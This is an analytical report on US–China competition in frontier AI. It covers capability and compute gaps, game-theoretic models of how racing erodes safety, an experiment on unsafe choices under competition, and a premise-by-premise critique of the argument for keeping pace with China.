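# Government responses to frontier AI competition with China: keeping pace, countering and copying

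## The competition and the choices open to governments

The United States and China lead in developing advanced artificial intelligence, and each government treats the other's progress as a reason to act. Private companies build nearly all of the systems, but governments influence how fast and how carefully the companies work through trade rules, permits, subsidies, military contracts and safety law.

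Most of the rivalry concerns frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at a given time. The same model can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The frontier advances quickly. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The record score rose from 169 to 174 when the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

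Anthropic's main American competitors are OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Google, which makes Gemini. In China, the start-ups Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai make the Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models. These start-ups compete with two large internet companies, Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, which makes the chatbot Doubao. Doubao has 345 million monthly users, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). Nvidia, an American company, dominates AI chip design, and its main Chinese rival is Huawei.

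Chips matter because developers need compute, meaning chips and computing capacity, to train and run models. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and the largest models have trillions of them. A developer with more compute can train a larger model, run more experiments and serve more customers. American companies can also afford more compute. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Chan's testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026).

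A trained model's parameters, or weights, fit in a file that its developer can publish or keep private. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access. Many leading Chinese developers publish theirs. Anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models, and the developer cannot recall them later, which affects safety as well as market share. Researchers who want to know how far China trails often compare open-weight models with closed ones. This does not exactly match a comparison of Chinese and American models, because Amazon's open-weight Ergo is American and Chinese models with private weights are left out.

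### How the gap narrowed

China's government set out its AI ambitions in the 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan. Chan describes the plan and the more recent "AI Plus" initiative as an effort to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, education and government services, more than a race to build the most powerful model.

In October 2022, the Biden administration moved to limit China's supply of compute by placing export controls (legal limits on supplying listed goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons) on advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It added more controls in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT within weeks of the first controls. Chow (2026) recalls in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts at the time put the American lead at three years or more.

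That estimate did not last. In December 2024 DeepSeek's V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on a composite of tests compiled by the research firm SemiAnalysis. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem step by step before answering, and people in Washington began to count the American lead in months.

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that the release caused open anxiety in Silicon Valley. Chow wrote that the US lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks" after K3 and a new Alibaba model appeared within days of each other.

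In at least one field the impression was wrong. On July 23 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a joint test of K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. One benchmark in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives a model a software flaw and measures whether it can build a complete working attack. K3 scored 32.2% overall. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

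### Where the two sides stood in late 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent general estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. On December 3, 2026, the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

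The 93-day gap depends on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by one each day until a better open-weight model appears, even though neither model has changed. So "two months" and "three months" both correctly describe the same pair of models. At release, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95, both longer than "weeks" implies. The trend is less steady than those two figures suggest, since Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model from 2024, was only 71 days behind at its release.

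A government would most like to know the lead time, which is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. Raschka instead calculated how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The two numbers agree only if both sides keep improving at the same rate, and nobody yet knows when a Chinese model will reach 368. Companies may also have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, and an outsider cannot tell which country's companies hold back more.

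The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a cyber-only version of Epoch AI's index and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led open-weight models in October 2026 with a score of 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, placed this between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released in April. By October the best closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests, so a difference of a month in the estimated gap means little.

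Britain's AISI independently reached a similar result. In July, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported tests of a newer Chinese model on three mock networks built for practice attacks. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which was released in June, four to five months before Kimi's weights were published.

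The figures disagree partly because they cover different models and partly because they measure different skills. Epoch AI's cyber comparison came out before Kimi K3.1 Pro did. A general index averages many abilities, so a model can be close behind on average but trail badly in one of them, as K3 did.

The measured gap also depends on which general test is used. Artificial Analysis, which produces the index Raschka used, runs a second index on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 at its launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). *How far behind are open models?*, an older comparison of 17 benchmarks, put open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the private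 figure is probably more accurate for unfamiliar work. If that pattern still holds, three months is a low estimate. A lead of roughly three to seven months, depending on the skill, fits most of the 2026 evidence.

The gap in compute is far larger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest AI data centers in China. They estimated its power capacity at 286 megawatts across four buildings by examining the cooling equipment in satellite images, since the heat a building can shed limits the power its chips can draw. They then used Huawei's sales record to infer which chips the buildings probably held. The three buildings already running had the equivalent of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX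 site in Tennessee that is the world's largest AI data center. The 90% range for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2 if the estimate for Colossus 2 is taken as exact.

Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. China's shortage of chips explains the gap, rather than electricity or buildings. Everlyn and colleagues put total data center capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China, a ratio of little more than two to one. But Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much total compute as Huawei.

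Figures for sites inside China leave out the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that relies on the South China Morning Post, remote access to foreign data centers gives China the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026, which would be about twelve times Horinger's capacity.

Rented chips are one reason China can stay within months of the frontier despite its shortage of compute. Chan gives three others. Chinese developers design models that activate only some of their parameters for each piece of text, which reduces the compute needed to run them. Some developers obtain smuggled chips, and some use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Chan thinks distillation explains only part of their progress and credits them with real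 innovations. Benchmarks measure what one copy of a model can do, so they don't show how compute limits the number of copies a company can run and the number of experiments it can do.

### Four kinds of response

After Kimi K3 came out, Chow found Washington divided over how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States, and how to persuade other countries to use American AI. The possible answers fall into four kinds.

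A government can try to keep pace, which means matching or exceeding a rival's results by any method. China added over 540 gigawatts of electricity generating capacity in 2025, while American companies warn that a power shortage will delay their data centers. To keep pace, Chan therefore urges American authorities to grant permits and grid connections faster.

A government can also counter its rival by trying to reduce the rival's capability or influence. The clearest example is the US chip controls of October 2022, which were meant to limit what Chinese companies could build and did nothing to improve American companies' own capabilities.

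A government copies a rival when it adopts the rival's method. China requires developers to clear chatbots with the state before offering them to the public. If American officials insisted on approving new models before release, the United States would be copying a Chinese method of control.

The fourth option is to agree on limits with China. Chan proposes common safety protocols and a channel for reporting suspicious use, because an attacker can split a job between American and Chinese models so that no single company sees enough to become alarmed. The two countries could do this while competing hard on everything else.

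A government can copy China without meaning to. Suppose the officials in the approval example had never thought about China and worried only that a new model would help criminals break into banks. Their motive might affect how they used their veto over what a company may publish, but the state would still have that veto, and companies would have the same reason as their Chinese counterparts to keep officials content.

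A country can keep pace with a rival without copying it. Chinese developers could not match American spending on compute, so they worked on efficiency and stayed close to their American competitors. Faster permits in the United States would help private companies build without putting the state in charge of what they build.

Some policies belong under two headings. Chan suggests that Washington might pay American companies to release open-weight models. This would be an attempt to keep pace with China in worldwide use, and it would also copy what Chinese developers now do. Meta's Llama models were the industry standard for open models before Alibaba's Qwen overtook them, so the method did not originate in China. A government that copies a method takes on its effects, whoever thought of it first, and those effects can be harmless or serious whether or not the policy gains any ground on China.

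## How rivalry reduces the care a country takes

Testing a frontier model and fixing the dangerous behavior that tests uncover both take time. A government that requires this work slows its own companies, and if a foreign rival is only months behind, the delay may use up much of their lead. This competitive pressure gives the government an incentive to accept more risk, because the rival may otherwise get ahead.

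Economists and political scientists study this pressure with small mathematical models. These leave out most of what real governments and companies do, so their percentages are not forecasts. But the models show which assumptions lead to haste, and readers can then judge whether those assumptions fit the United States and China.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that much of the later work cites. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and picks a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first, so a weaker team can catch up by taking fewer precautions.

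After that, only the winner's safety level, s, matters. The project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, teams differ widely in capability and cutting precautions seldom changes who wins, but when µ is small, the winner depends largely on how many precautions each team takes.

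The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, since the rival would have succeeded with probability s, so the gain is εse/µ. The cost is ε/n, which is the extra risk of disaster multiplied by the one-in-n chance that this team wins. The gain equals the cost when

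s = µ / (e × n)

and s stops at 1 if the formula gives more. The chance of disaster, 1 − s, therefore rises with enmity and with the number of teams.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
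| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak sees that it can win only by cutting precautions. When every team knows all the capabilities, the strongest always wins. It can keep a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, because at that level the second team no longer gains by choosing a lower one. The leader can therefore be completely safe if it is far in front, but has to give up nearly all its precautions if a rival is just behind.

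Both patterns have exceptions. When µ and enmity are both low, full knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. Adding teams can also lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and five teams are seldom all weak.

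Governments can do little about µ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking in winning the race, because it depends mostly on the technology. They have more influence over enmity, which is how much each team dislikes the idea of another team winning. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. They add that a government that hides its progress to avoid a close race may make trust harder to build.

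### What rivals know about each other

Benchmark comparisons and satellite estimates show each country how close the other is, so they might do harm if full knowledge is dangerous. Results from later models are more mixed. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states instead of teams. States that learn about each other's capability may find they are far apart and relax, or find they are close and compete harder. In this model, public information is less risky overall than private information, except in highly decisive races, where a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely.

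*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until they choose to stop for good, and varies how quickly each learns that the other has stopped. The danger depends on how far the leader has gone. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point at which it would stop even if it believed its rival was about to stop. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, racing forever can become self-enforcing, and disaster is then certain. The same happens if each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop.

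The two results are consistent because the rivals learn different things in each model. In the 2013 model, teams learn how strong a rival is and make one choice that they can't revise. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that learn whether a rival has shown restraint and can then respond. They note that their model may also apply to the United States and China. Those governments can get evidence of a rival's capability much more easily than evidence of its restraint. Satellite images can show how large a Chinese data center is, but not whether the engineers inside have paused a training run. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, both from 2026, model when rivals would slow down together, which is relevant to possible agreements with China.

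Newer work also finds that the number of competitors matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm that had dropped out as hard as one that had stayed in, so the firm may as well try to win. A country is in a similar position, since a catastrophe would affect it even if it had left the race.

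Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, asked when states deploy a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. If hostility is moderate, or the lagging country is not very capable, that country holds back unless it catches up with the leader. If hostility is high and the lagging country is capable, it may deploy the technology even while it is behind. China's AI companies are capable, so on this account the level of hostility matters.

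### When relative strength is all that counts

Some officials and analysts think of security purely as an advantage over the rival. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put this view into a formula:

security of country i = mᵢ − ψ × mⱼ

Here mᵢ is the country's own AI capability, mⱼ is its rival's, and ψ is a positive number that measures the strength of the rivalry. If both sides improve by ten points, the country is no more secure when ψ = 1 and less secure when ψ is greater than 1.

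Catalini and colleagues add that the work of making AI systems do what people intend slows the growth of capability. By the formula, a country that pauses to do this work while its rival continues becomes less secure. Both countries therefore cut safety to the lowest workable level, which is below what would be best for the world. Strategic defeat also seems an immediate danger, unlike the future danger from badly controlled AI.

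Much of this conclusion follows from the formula's lack of a term for catastrophe. A country that maximizes security as the formula defines it will cut safety however dangerous the technology is. The value of ψ does not affect that choice, because one more point of a country's own capability always adds one point of security. But ψ does determine how much each country loses when the other advances, and so how much it would give up to hold the other back. At ψ = 1, taking a point of capability away from China adds as much to US security as gaining one at home. The formula therefore explains why governments restrict a rival's chips better than it explains how much care they should take.

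### A game with two states

In a simple example that includes the risk of catastrophe, two states are each developing a powerful AI system, and each chooses to be Careful or Hasty. Each has an even chance of winning if they choose alike, but if they choose differently, the Hasty state wins 80% of the time. A catastrophe follows 5% of Careful wins and 25% of Hasty wins. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, losing without one is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −D to each state. These numbers are made up for illustration.

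Suppose one state is Hasty and the other Careful. The Hasty state wins safely with probability 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. The chance of a catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.21, since either state might win. The Hasty state can therefore expect 0.6 − 0.21D. The same arithmetic gives a state's expected result in each case:

| This state's choice | Rival is Careful | Rival is Hasty |
|---|---|---|
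| Careful | 0.475 − 0.05D | 0.19 − 0.21D |
| Hasty | 0.6 − 0.21D | 0.375 − 0.25D |

Against a Careful rival, a country does better by being hasty if 0.6 − 0.21D is greater than 0.475 − 0.05D, which means 0.16D must be less than 0.125, or D below about 0.78. Against a Hasty rival, it does better by being hasty if 0.375 − 0.25D is greater than 0.19 − 0.21D, which means D must be below about 4.6.

Below 0.78, a state does better by being Hasty whatever its rival does. Both states end up Hasty, although each would be better off if both were Careful. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because each side gains by breaking its promise even when the other keeps its own.

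When D, the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning, is between 0.78 and about 4.6, each state does best to match the other, so neither wants to change if both are Careful or both are Hasty. This is a Stag Hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together and who settle for rabbits if they doubt each other. The outcome depends on trust. If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good (D = 1), a state should be Careful only if it is at least 81% sure that its rival will be. At D = 2 it needs to be only 35% sure, and at D = 4 about 5%.

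Above 4.6, care is the better choice whatever the rival does. But care by one state alone reduces the chance of catastrophe only a fifth as much as care by both. The chance is 25% when both are Hasty, 21% when only one is, and 5% when both are Careful.

Which of these games is being played depends on how dangerous each government believes a Hasty win would be, and the two may disagree. Suppose both put D, how bad a catastrophe would be, at 5, but one thinks a Hasty win brings a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other thinks 25%. For the first government, the two thresholds rise to about 6.1 and 26, so it will be Hasty no matter what its rival does. The second will be Careful no matter what.

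How much care a government takes also depends on what it thinks its rival believes about the danger. A government in the middle range that thinks its rival sees no danger will expect the rival to hurry, and will hurry in response. American officials who say that China will never slow down are therefore giving the United States a reason to hurry, whether or not they are right about China.

The result also depends on how much haste speeds a state up. If a Hasty state beat a Careful one only 60% of the time instead of 80%, care would be the better choice at every level of D, even zero, because the Hasty state would win slightly more often but spoil more of its victories. Much of the case for cutting safety work rests on the assumption that the work takes a lot of time, which deserves as much scrutiny as the claims about danger.

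Other authors reach similar conclusions with different games. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, each side either builds AI far beyond human ability or pauses. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race changes from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a Stag Hunt once the chance of catastrophe passes 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons or the chance of a first strike makes the outcome worse, but dangers that threaten both countries could make cooperation possible. Fudenberg and Koh find the same change among firms.

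In all of these games, a catastrophe hits both sides. That assumption suits a worldwide loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, but it is much less suited to a failure confined to one country's hospitals or banks. A government has no selfish reason to become more careful because of a rival's local accidents, and it may even gain from them.

### An experiment with paired players

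People do not always act as the equations predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and paired them. Each participant played a company developing a technology and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. A Safe move advanced the company by 1 step and an Unsafe move by 1.5. An Unsafe move also earned more in that round, whatever the opponent did. Races lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and nobody knew in advance which round would be the last. The company ahead at the end won 100 units.

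Each Unsafe move raised only that player's risk of a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Setbacks applied only to players who won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% chance of a setback.

The researchers had preregistered their hypotheses, meaning that they wrote them down publicly before collecting the data. They expected players to be safer when the maximum risk was higher, and they expected a separate test of each player's appetite for risk to predict Unsafe moves. Both hypotheses failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often at 90% as at 60%, and their appetite for risk predicted nothing. (The researchers added the 10% group later.)

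The findings in the paper's title came from exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns after their planned tests had failed. Their regressions covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that players followed their opponents. When a player had just moved Safe in a level race, the odds of moving Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just moved Unsafe.

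The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just moved Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of moving Unsafe by about a fifth to a quarter. This was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for the player's first move, and then narrowly (p = 0.048). When a player had just moved Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being ahead was instead associated with slightly higher estimated odds of moving Unsafe. These analyses were exploratory, so the patterns could be due to chance and would need to be tested in a new experiment.

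The experiment also had no group of people working alone, and the incentive to beat a rival never changed. It can therefore show how people behaved while competing, but not whether competition made them less careful.

Unlike a government, each of these players was one person who could see the opponent's last move, accumulated risk and exact position. A government sees a rival's published models and some test scores, but rarely knows how much safety work a foreign company did or skipped. It must respond to an impression that can be wrong, as it partly was in the alarm over Kimi K3.

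A government also contains many decision-makers. Legislators, agencies and courts can slow a hasty decision, or a frightened faction can push one through. The participants risked only their own earnings, whereas officials who accept a danger expose millions of others to it. States could plausibly answer one Unsafe move with another, as the participants did, because officials often justify their choices by what a rival has just done. But the experiment did not measure how strong that habit is in Washington or Beijing.

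### What experts expect

Direct evidence is scarce, so expert judgment is useful. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts rated the expected severity of competitive dynamics, defined as developers or "state-like actors" rushing to release AI to gain an advantage, at 3.49 out of 5. This tied with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of a list of 24 risks.

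On average, the experts who rated this risk estimated a 16.6% chance (95% interval for the average: 12.0% to 21.6%) that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and organizations added no new AI safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical, affordable safeguards, the estimate fell to about 7%, one of the largest drops in the survey. Most of these experts evidently think governments can reduce the effects of a race.

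Competitive dynamics ranked lower, outside the top five, when every expert named the three risks that worried them most. Some may have seen racing as a cause of other risks, such as cyberattacks, and named those instead. The financial threshold is also low for a technology that attracts hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. The definition covers both companies and states, so the 16.6% doesn't show how much of the danger the experts would attribute to rivalry between the United States and China.

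### Separating the causes of haste

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure what makes competitors hurry. The model covers three AI companies, from the point where AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to the point where it outperforms the best human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, which makes every later stage less dangerous.

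Gan identifies three reasons for a lab to hurry. The simplest is impatience, since a payoff that comes sooner is worth more. The second is an externality, or harm that falls on others. A catastrophe caused by one lab would ruin all three labs, so each counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. The third is competition for the commercial prize that goes to the market leader.

A lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard enough. The total hazard is a running sum of danger, where about 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule bound all the labs equally, a reduction of 0.0025 would justify the month. A racing lab requires a reduction of about 0.083, of which 0.0025 comes from impatience, 0.005 from the externality and 0.075 from the contest.

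In Gan's main scenario, the racing labs finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%, a drop of 69 percentage points. Removing only the contest lowers the chance from 75% to 12%, which is 63 of those points. But if the externality is removed first, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 27 points. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed, including the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap.

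These shares depend heavily on the inputs. The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not a measurement. If racing carries a 25% chance instead, the contest's average share falls to 44% and the externality becomes the larger cause. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their compute into research, so any haste the other two causes can't explain counts as competition. Real labs may hurry partly because their leaders think the danger is smaller than Gan assumes.

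Some results depend less on the exact split. If one lab alone slows to the pace a common rule would set, it achieves only 27% of the reduction in risk that the rule would bring, close to the one-fifth in the game with two states. The chance of catastrophe rises with the number of labs, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Requiring more safety work reduces the risk less than one might expect, because labs use part of the added safety to go faster. When every lab must raise the share of compute it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%.

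All three causes have counterparts among governments. Officials who face an election in two years have reason to want AI's economic benefits soon. A government is more cautious than a company because it counts the harm a catastrophe would do to its own citizens, but it may give little weight to deaths abroad. It also wants the military and economic advantages of being first. Only this last cause comes from rivalry with China, so better relations with Beijing would weaken it but not the other two.

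Gan's model includes three competing domestic labs and no foreign rivals, yet it still produces a race with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have strong reasons to hurry even without Chinese competition, so a government that relaxes its safety rules to keep up with China also relaxes them for companies that are racing one another.

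## The argument for keeping pace with China, tested premise by premise

Most people who want the United States to move fast on AI accept that haste is dangerous, but they think that falling behind China would be worse. Their argument has four premises:

1. Advanced AI may give the country that leads in it a large or lasting advantage.
2. China will build advanced AI whatever other countries do.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse than an American or allied one.
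4. Moving faster improves the odds of a good outcome by more than it adds risk.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. The essay is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He expected that AI systems able to do AI research would speed up their own improvement, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion. He thought China's models at the time were no better than those of second-tier American companies, but that China could catch up by building data centers faster and stealing American algorithms.

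Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the strongest recent version of the argument for keeping pace. It compares two futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead because Washington has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and disrupted Chinese distillation of American models. In the other, Washington has done neither, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and the Chinese state puts them to use quickly. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this debate. It competes with Chinese developers for customers, and its main requests (tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and government help in promoting American AI abroad) would hold those competitors back or bring Anthropic business.

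### How large an advantage, and for how long

Aschenbrenner's main example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He attributes the difference to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. He expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. The leading country might even be able to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them, for example by using better sensors to find its submarines.

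The military value of an AI lead depends heavily on its length. If AI makes military research ten times as fast, a lead of two to three years would equal the 20 to 30 year technological lead seen in the Gulf War. A lead of three to seven months, roughly what the 2026 evidence suggests the United States has, would equal only two and a half to six years. Aschenbrenner responds that in a very rapid intelligence explosion, a few months could separate AI that matches people from AI that far exceeds them. Nobody has observed such an explosion, so nobody can yet test this version of the premise.

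Critics doubt that any lead would last. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, notes that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. AI companies match one another faster than that. Anthropic's Mythos Preview drew attention in April 2026 for its skill at finding software flaws, but Graylin cites newer tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, did about as well. *The Great AI Game*, published by the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, reports that open-weight models consistently close the gap to the frontier within months, giving less powerful states access to advanced AI.

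Armed forces also adopt AI slowly. Graylin writes that certifying a model for secret US military work can take over 12 months, and that planners of recent operations against Iran reportedly used a version of Claude that was 20 months old. A lead of a few months could disappear before the armed forces could use the better model. But a government that believed it held a decisive weapon would probably speed up certification, so this objection is weaker for superintelligence than for today's models.

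The nuclear claim is also disputed. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent attacker. They add that an unfounded fear of a first strike could still make a government quicker to fire in a crisis.

Anthropic makes a more modest claim than Aschenbrenner. It warns that the word "race" wrongly implies a finish line, and it expects a continuing contest over the quality of models, their use at home, their sale abroad and each country's political stability. But it thinks a lead can grow, because a company with more compute can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and its models can then help build their successors.

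Most of Graylin's objections don't defeat this modest version, although recent history is evidence against the idea that being ahead helps a country get further ahead. The United States has had far more compute than China since 2022, yet the gap between their models has narrowed. The modest version also justifies less risk, because a great risk might be worth taking to avoid permanent defeat, but not to gain an advantage that a rival could erode within a year or two.

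### What China is trying to build

The premise that China will build advanced AI whatever others do combines a claim about China's aims with a claim that American conduct won't change them. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI. He said China is competing in other areas, namely efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. The Chinese company Unitree says it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robotics is a key target of a new $138 billion national venture capital fund.

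Official plans mostly fit that description. The AI Plus plan of August 2025 does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article adds that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize the country's compute, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would require. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* notes that the plan doesn't mention the United States or competition either. The plan aims to integrate AI into six key areas, with adoption reaching 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

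China's handling of American chips supports the same conclusion. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, Beijing made Chinese companies seek approval to buy them. Graylin cites remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggesting that Nvidia had sold none. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would be unlikely to reject chips that its companies want, unless it saw dependence on American suppliers as the greater long-term danger.

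The companies that make China's best models have more ambitious goals than those in the official plans. The chief executives of Moonshot and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) say their mission is to reach AGI by scaling up language models, according to American Affairs. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI too.

Official language also shifted a little in 2026. The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature approved in March, mentions AI more than fifty times, nearly five times as often as the previous plan. It says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence." Transformer reads this as cautious wording that commits the state to no particular approach, and notes that the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence." American Affairs sees "new reasons" to think party officials take superintelligence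 seriously, and cites a March 2026 article in the newsletter ChinaTalk on Chinese hopes of reaching AGI through self-improving AI. But it concludes that Beijing has not yet settled on one approach. That fits the evidence better than the idea that Beijing is secretly racing to build AGI or is indifferent to it.

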